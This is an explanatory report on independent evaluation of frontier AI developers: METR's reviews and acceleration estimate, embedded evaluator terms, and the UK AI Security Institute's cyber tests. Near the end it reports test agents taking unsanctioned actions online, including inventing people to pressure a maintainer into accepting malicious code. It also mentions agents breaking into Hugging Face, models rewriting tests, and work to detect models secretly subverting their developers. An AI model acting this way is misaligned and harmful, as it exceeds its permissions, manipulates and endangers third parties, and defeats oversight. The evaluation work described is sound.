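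Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at slipping a suspicious side task into ordinary work without attracting attention. It then told METR in private correspondence that the experiments behind this finding had methodological problems and that the true ability was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had mistakes nobody had caught. METR also withdrew a minor objection after Anthropic explained what had caused a change in the model's behaviour. The review does not give the explanation, so readers have to trust METR's judgement that it was good.

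When METR announced its first review, it distinguished reviews from assessments in which the evaluator builds its own case for risk or safety. In a review, the developer chooses the claims and supplies most of the evidence, and the reviewer looks for weak steps. A competent reviewer has a good chance of noticing that a conclusion does not follow, but a much smaller chance of noticing a danger the developer left out, since it starts from the developer's list. In March, METR did propose adding to Anthropic's list of key assumptions that no other major developer was using a Claude model at scale with weaker safeguards. But a reviewer can make such additions only if it happens to think of them. Agreement in a review is therefore better evidence that the developer argued well than that the model is safe.

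Two months later, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating its own research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic gave METR a confidential supplement containing an internal review, some monitoring results and the questions from a staff survey. The negative finding makes METR's favourable reviews more credible, because it shows that METR can publish criticism of a company whose cooperation it depends on. Anthropic's conclusion may still be true, but finding out how much AI was speeding up its research required measuring it.

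### Measuring how fast Anthropic's models improve

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to measure how fast its models were improving and how much of the improvement came from using AI to develop AI. If that share is large, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, before anyone has prepared safeguards. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic provided data on training methods and computing power, test results for unreleased models, its own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for future models.

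METR also interviewed about 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people.

The measurement used an index that Anthropic calls AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number for each model. METR compared how fast that number had risen for Anthropic's models before and after October 2025. If it rose by $g_1$ points a year before that date and $g_2$ points a year afterwards, the acceleration is

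$$a = \frac{g_2}{g_1}$$

and one year at the new rate brings as much progress as *a* years at the old one. METR estimated that *a* was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends a good deal on which models are included. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 system card. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. These three models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this difference may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other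 companies' models.

The right-hand column of this table converts each estimate into months of progress at the old rate.

| Estimate | Acceleration | One year now equals, at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | 20 months |
| METR, with unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 23 months (18 to 34) |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 | 17 months |
| METR, range across other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 months |
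| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) | 24 months (16 to 36) |

The confidence interval in the second row covers only statistical uncertainty and assumes that the index and the method are sound. The last row is METR's judgement, which also took into account evidence that the index does not capture. Most of the METR staff on the project believed that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. They limited the claim to well-specified tasks, where a program can check the answer, because they were less sure about broader work.

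METR listed reasons its estimate might be too high or too low. It might be too high if progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. For instance, if the normal earlier rate was 10% higher than the measured one, an acceleration of 1.9 becomes 1.7 with no change in the recent data. The estimate might be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, and because growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in practical effects.

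The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and made a very tentative guess that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the effects simply add up, that guess implies Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, instead of twice that rate. METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

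### Why staff surveys counted for little

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls on the company's Slack, those using the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with another model. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

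A simple calculation shows how large the gap between the two can be. Suppose that half the time a research project takes is work an employee can do 12 times faster with AI, and that the other half is waiting for experiments to run, which AI does not shorten. The project then speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/12} \approx 1.85$$

So an employee could be right about a twelvefold gain in her own work even if the project as a whole became less than twice as fast. The shares in this example are invented, and METR did not derive its estimate this way.

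Employees may also be wrong about their own productivity. In its May review, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way the company had framed them, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR did use staff interviews and surveys in November. It thought they pointed towards a doubling, though they were hard to interpret, and it relied on them for the observation that AI mostly assisted researchers and had not replaced them.

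On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report containing the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2". METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR could say only that Anthropic had not made its case. After eleven weeks with the company's data, it could say that a specific conclusion might well be wrong, which is the main advantage of an investigation over a review.

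### The redactions and Anthropic's defence of them

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and to say whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...".

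METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Scripps News notes that the redactions also limited how precisely METR could report its estimates of the acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, the limits on ideas, computing power or data that might slow further progress.

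Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. METR wrote that people would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for questions this important, because they could not examine the evidence, compare it with evidence from elsewhere and reach their own view.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply posted by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work. He accepted that the company's extensive redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would have been commercially sensitive and might have shown other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision,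 though the company was still weighing it. He also said that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, and that the project was separate from Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

His argument about safety is reasonable. If a method speeds up AI research, describing it may well help people who would use it with less care. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company would have made them for safety alone. In the two sabotage reviews, METR had looked at each redacted passage and told readers that little depended on it, but in November it had to tell them that a great deal depended on the redacted material.

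### Believing the conclusion without the evidence

Redacting evidence is different from suppressing a finding. In the formula for a clean report, *q* was the chance that a bad finding never appears. Here the main finding did appear, although it was unwelcome to a company that had recently told the public its speed-up was below two. The redactions limit what readers can know about *s*, the chance that METR's methods would catch an error. Readers cannot see how METR interpreted ambiguous data, so they cannot judge its interpretation, and no outside critic can find a mistake and publish it. The errors in FrontierMath survived for a year and a half even though Epoch had all the problems and was free to recheck them.

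By Hardwig's test, a reader needs good reasons to think that METR has good reasons for its conclusions. METR's earlier criticism of Anthropic and its candour about the redactions both count. It also helps that the result went against METR's expectations. METR wrote that a marked acceleration in Anthropic's overall progress would be surprising, because returns to research tend to diminish and progress depends on growth in computing power. METR's donors fund it to study dangers of this kind, which might incline it to find one, but there is less reason to suspect that bias when a team has changed its mind than when it has found what it expected.

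Anthropic's interests are harder to determine. It was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, and investors may welcome faster progress, but its chief executive had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but his agreement adds little evidence because he was looking at the same data.

For some of the evidence, trusting METR also means trusting Anthropic. Anthropic supplied the test scores of its unreleased models, and METR could not examine those models freely. If the scores are wrong, METR's calculation is wrong too, however honest and skilful its staff are. The scores matter because, as thezvi observes, someone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

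METR's claim that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before is well supported, since every method it tried gave a figure above one, though the lowest was only 1.1. The figure of two is a best guess, which outsiders can test by measuring the newer models if Anthropic releases them. The share of the acceleration due to AI is much less certain, and later model releases won't settle it, because outsiders would need to know how Anthropic's researchers spent their time.

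The claim that nothing is likely to stop further progress in the next twelve months deserves the least confidence. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail, and it was not confident in its final view. Readers have none of that detail, so they cannot tell whether more would have changed METR's view again.

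## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR could not search Anthropic's systems freely for its November report, so it relied largely on what the company gave it. Embedded evaluators belong to an outside organisation but work inside the company, with access to its internal systems and the people who build its models. This gives them a better chance of finding information the developer did not think to share or preferred to withhold. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let such evaluators in, but on quite different terms.

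Anthropic compares the idea to bank supervision. According to Clubic, Anthropic argues that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider can, so regulators station examiners inside the bank to spot dangerous risk-taking early. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for the state and the bank cannot remove them, while AI evaluators are there at the company's invitation.

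### From short visits to the September pledges

Evaluators had worked inside both companies before, for a few weeks at a time. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the devices it issued them never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators had no independent right to disclose the redactions.

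On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised embedded evaluators as a first step. He said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the same day that his company would follow, and promised "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how to conduct it.

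### What the companies agreed to

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The details of Faculty's access and reporting were still undecided at the time. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's conduct late in training. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of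 a model's internal workings), will monitor training runs.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff; SecureBio and Faculty on narrower terms | Apollo Research (a team of six), METR, Transluce, Goodfire |
| How long | METR since October 2026, with no end date reported | Apollo four months; Transluce six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Access | METR: roughly that of the company's own risk teams, minus customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, data and records for each project; some pre-approved staff; no internal Slack |
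| Choice of questions | METR sets its own methods and criteria; Anthropic sets a narrow scope for SecureBio | Agreed in advance; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
| Right to publish | METR without approval; SecureBio only with approval | Apollo two reports; Transluce nothing on internal-only models; Goodfire some findings |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed beforehand, which METR may dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect on its conclusions |
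| Payment | METR takes none; Anthropic pays Accenture | METR takes none; unclear for the others |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the three-tier system described in the Anthropic column. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it so far. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. According to Clubic, newer partners start in a lower tier so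 that Anthropic can find out whether they keep secrets and have the skills and resources for the work.

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's practices and incidents and on the risk from Anthropic's models, so its work could amount to an audit. OpenAI has agreed to something closer to verification. Apollo, for example, will check four claims, which thezvi quotes from the announcement: that training did not reward subversion, that hard tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had recommended this design, in which the evaluator tries to confirm or refute a developer's stated claims. The design is useful because a single clear case of attempted subversion in the logs would refute the third claim. But as thezvi notes, none of the four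 projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, but the scope it agreed with OpenAI was narrower, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. The two have provisionally agreed on a second, wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

### How much the evaluators can see

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time, which makes their findings less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. To provide a common vocabulary, Charnock and colleagues propose a classification of access for tests of dangerous capabilities that treats model access, information and time separately. An evaluator may have plenty of one and little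 of another, so a phrase like OpenAI's "deep access" is hard to interpret.

Testers commonly call their access to a model black-box when they can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer can. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's internal workings, and grey-box access lies between the two. By this standard METR and Apollo have grey-box access at OpenAI, because they can test unreleased models or checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) that no customer sees. Goodfire comes closest to white-box access because it analyses model internals, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the public may learn the least from its work. At Anthropic, METR has at least grey-box access, but not full white-box access, because Anthropic withholds the model architecture. The company says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval,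 when the stakes justify it.

METR's advantage at Anthropic is greatest in access to information. Its staff have company hardware, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. At OpenAI, each evaluator gets the records its agreed project requires. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI often also approves each member of the evaluator's team and chooses which employees they can talk to. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses a security risk or would compromise intellectual property.

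Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her on why conversations matter: "They help you find your blind spots." For example, an engineer might tell a colleague on Slack that a new model has started rewriting tests when it works overnight, and nobody might file a report. An evaluator working from a list of relevant documents would never see the remark, but one who shares an office with the engineers might hear about it.

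Transluce's six weeks are about twice as long as the earlier visits to each company, and Apollo's four months are several times as long. Both are still short for questions about training, because a model can change a lot between versions. METR's work at Anthropic has no announced end, so METR may be able to follow a model from training to release and see whether Anthropic does what it said it would.

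### Who decides what the public reads

Amodei promised that evaluators could publish without editorial control, but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position with some evaluators. Reuters also saw a contract, of a kind the companies already use, that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

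Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve the reports of new ones. OpenAI said that it wanted only its usual right to redact confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Both replies are only partial denials, because Anthropic still requires approval of new evaluators' reports and OpenAI would still decide what counts as confidential.

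Under the final terms, Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly that a redaction went too far, without revealing the redacted material. These terms are a considerable improvement on OpenAI's summer pilot, but they do not guarantee a readable report. METR had a similar right to object in its separate study of Anthropic's research speed, and Anthropic still removed most of the important evidence.

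Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows redaction of any confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but does not allow redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

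The rule is not absurd, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and a company should be able to correct them. But how much a refusal tells the reader depends on how often OpenAI refuses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employees make 100 statements to Apollo and that 20 of them reveal a real problem. If OpenAI declines to attest to 18 of those 20 and to 8 of the 80 harmless ones, then

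$$P(\text{problem} \mid \text{refusal}) = \frac{18}{18+8} \approx 69\%$$

A reader who learns of a refusal then has good reason to suspect a problem. If OpenAI also refuses 48 of the harmless statements, perhaps because its lawyers are cautious about everything, the figure falls to 18/66 (about 27%), barely above the reader's initial 20%. So OpenAI could make its refusals almost meaningless without breaking the agreement. Apollo could prevent this by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many it received, if its terms allow that.

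Evaluators may also hold back for reasons outside their contracts. METR and Redwood investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They stood by their findings and said that the edits OpenAI prompted had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

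### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. The statement also mentions a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described in an open letter, without specifying it. OpenAI denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said it was still committed to embedding outside evaluators. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three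 of leaking the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with this person to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally, without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. According to Associated Press'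 *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the open letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

Outsiders cannot determine who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with both a leak and ordinary caution about private conversations. OpenAI may have good reasons not to describe the information, since describing it could reveal it. Either way, an employee considering telling an evaluator something awkward now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with outside safety researchers, but not exactly what they did wrong.

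Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches its team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but then the company knows who is talking. METR had proposed on 14 October that developers allow private staff interviews. Without private interviews, an evaluator that is free to publish everything it learns may still learn less, because people who know about a fault keep quiet.

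### The evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September, before any of these terms were public, evaluators and researchers published an open letter about what such terms should contain. It has more than 200 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The first condition in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is that evaluators be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. At a minimum, this means AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.

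METR meets the minimum at both companies. Clubic reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still doubt its independence from Anthropic because both have roots in the AI safety movement. The same objection applies to much of the field, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is some evidence of its independence.

Faculty's position is weaker. The letter does not forbid ordinary fees, so Anthropic's direct payment to Accenture, Faculty's owner, for the first phase is not by itself a breach. But according to Clubic, Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, which makes it hard to describe Faculty as free of other significant business with Anthropic. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on it financially. Anthropic says the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for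 this work, which would at least end the company's control over the fee.

The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But OpenAI's interest in buying it, and the fact that its findings go mainly to OpenAI's staff, make Goodfire look more like a specialist contractor than a verifier for the public.

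Full editorial control is even rarer. METR comes closest at Anthropic, where it can publish its conclusions without permission, while SecureBio clearly lacks it. Apollo controls its conclusions but not all of the evidence for them. Transluce cannot tell the public anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be its most capable.

The letter's second condition is that companies use several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. OpenAI does better on this condition, with four organisations against Anthropic's one at the highest tier. But the four organisations' projects barely overlap, so they may have few occasions to disagree. METR also works inside both companies, so it may miss the same problems at both.

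The third condition is transparency about methods, findings, access and terms. Apollo has published its terms, including the unflattering ones, and will list in its reports the questions it could not assess. Anthropic has described its tiers and what it withholds. Outsiders can therefore criticise both arrangements in detail, which they could not do with most earlier contracts.

The signatories also want protection from retaliation, which is hard to guarantee while companies choose their own evaluators. A company that dislikes a report can simply invite someone else next time. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

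### Six people in a large company

Even an evaluator with ideal terms can read only part of what a lab produces. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave something important unread. He also points out that big banks get teams of resident examiners with decades of practice. Krell's firm works in security, so he may be inclined to favour more testing, but the labs' staff numbers support his point. Jasmine Wang estimated that the 1,386 signatories of a petition for slower AI development made up 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier AI companies, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. That would mean those companies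 employ about 14,000 to 17,000 people in total.

For some questions, though, a small team can do more than its size suggests, because a random sample does not have to cover much of the whole. If a model misbehaves in a share *r* of its tasks, the number of randomly chosen transcripts that gives a 95% chance of including at least one case is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

To find misbehaviour that occurs in one task out of 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 transcripts, almost regardless of whether the company holds a million or a billion. If six people each read 40 a day, which would be fast for long tasks, they would finish in 125 working days, or about six months. Apollo's team of six has four months. The readers would also have to recognise misbehaviour when they see it, do no other work, and draw the sample themselves. If the company selects the transcripts, reading more of them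 may not help.

Sampling is likely to miss events that happen only once. A manager's decision to ignore a warning may appear in a single email, and a team could read for years without finding it unless somebody mentions it. So limits on talking to employees matter more for a small team than a large one.

### Secrets, security and missing standards

The companies impose these limits mainly because evaluators could carry trade secrets to a competitor. Anthropic withholds model architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR's team there works in isolation under binding agreements, so even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see the team's work. In the October talks, the companies also discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. A strict ban on working at two companies would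 shrink an already small pool of qualified people.

An evaluator can also leak secrets by accident. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Still, each organisation that holds a company's secrets is another target for attackers. That risk is a fair argument for keeping the work on company devices and premises, but it does not explain why an evaluator should need permission to talk to an employee in the same building.

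Another of OpenAI's reasons is that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet. It says it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its description of the agreements as a first phase. Standards are indeed unsettled, but by mid-November OpenAI had several proposals available, including the open letter, Apollo's principles, METR's proposals and the terms Anthropic had given METR a month earlier. Korbak called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI could answer him by widening the next round of agreements, starting with METR's second assessment, whose scope is still open.

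## The UK AI Security Institute as a government tester

The UK's AI Security Institute, set up in November 2023, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but it has no power to make a developer hand over a model. It describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe and beneficial. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026).

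Developers give the AI Security Institute access to models before release and let it switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In a plan from before February 2025, the institute described testing models in tiers. A light, automated round takes a week or two, including the report. If the results are surprising, staff add manual tests. A large jump in ability can lead to several weeks of work by outside specialists and trials with human volunteers.

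### What a government adds

The institute is publicly funded and, like METR, needs no income from developers. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the institute's, which implies that the institute receives about $80 million. METR's donors pledged nearly as much in six months, so the institute's advantage over a non-profit is not mainly the size of its budget.

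A bigger advantage is that a government can give its staff security clearance and show them classified intelligence, which METR cannot do. To judge whether a model's skill is dangerous, a tester needs a risk model, which sets out how the skill could lead to real harm. The institute has written that detailed risk models often depend on highly sensitive information about these paths to harm and the people who might follow them. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, also works with the institute and turns findings about AI into advice for businesses.

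The institute's public mandate gives it a better claim to the right to judge. A minister answers to Parliament for its work, and voters who dislike that work at least know whom to hold responsible. The institute also has the government's attention. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that AI might outpace human oversight, though they were highly uncertain. Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, the day the institute published it.

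### Claude Mythos Preview and the simulated network

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which tests a new Anthropic model. The evaluation begins with short, separate hacking puzzles. The model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. Before April 2025, no model had solved any at that level.

The harder test used a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company's network so that a model can attack it without touching a real one. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control, and the institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

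Anthropic then supplied a newer version of Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version finished 6 of 10 attempts. The last column of this table gives a 95% confidence interval for each model's true success rate, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Attempts that finished all 32 steps | 95% interval for the true rate |
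|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April report | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

A single success shows that a model can do a task, but ten attempts are too few to measure its reliability well. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished six attempts and the older version finished three. If the two had been equally able, the newer one would have had at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time by chance. A real improvement is more likely given that the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before.

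Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment. When the earlier version of the model failed this test, the institute warned that the failure did not show it was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first. A careless tester could easily have reported the same failure as reassuring.

Any model tested before release may also be weaker than the version released. Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes some early disagreement about Mythos to people having tested an internal checkpoint, while Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version. The institute's first figures therefore seem to describe a weaker model than the one Anthropic released.

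The institute acknowledged that its network was easy to attack. Nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and Mythos Preview started with access to it and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but said the tests did not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The institute did not judge in either post whether Anthropic should release the model or whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough.

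The test also measured only the model's ability to attack. The institute told it to attack, so the results don't show what it would do without that instruction.

### Why the institute does not certify models

The institute's view that the science was too young for certification is now at least 21 months old. It does not appear to have formally restated or withdrawn that view, but its later writing is consistent with it. In May 2026 it called evaluations an imperfect measure of AI's real-world impact. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the November letter as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. That finding would make it hard for the institute to certify such a system as safe.

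Its own measurements give another reason for caution. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length grows about sixfold in a year,

$$2^{12/4.7} \approx 5.9$$

so a threshold that looked demanding in one annual review would be out of date by the next. The estimate is rough. The institute had timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and used expert guesses for the rest. Leaving out any single model moved the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, and Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so the tasks could no longer show where its limit lay.

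New tests also become outdated quickly. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that in December the institute published results showing that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50. The institute had expected to use that test for several months. OpenAI replied that it had released the model with stricter safeguards than the tested version had. That may well be true, and the institute had measured the model's underlying ability, while customers would use the model with its safeguards on.

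### Nineteen actions on the live internet

In July 2026 the institute compared an existing cyber range with a new one. It ran seven models on them in 122 runs and gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They found that an agent had been acting against real people and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The activity had begun on 25 July.

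The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a volunteer maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. Other actions included sending harmful files to strangers. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. *Scientific American* repeats the finding but attributes it to the institute, so readers still have only one source.

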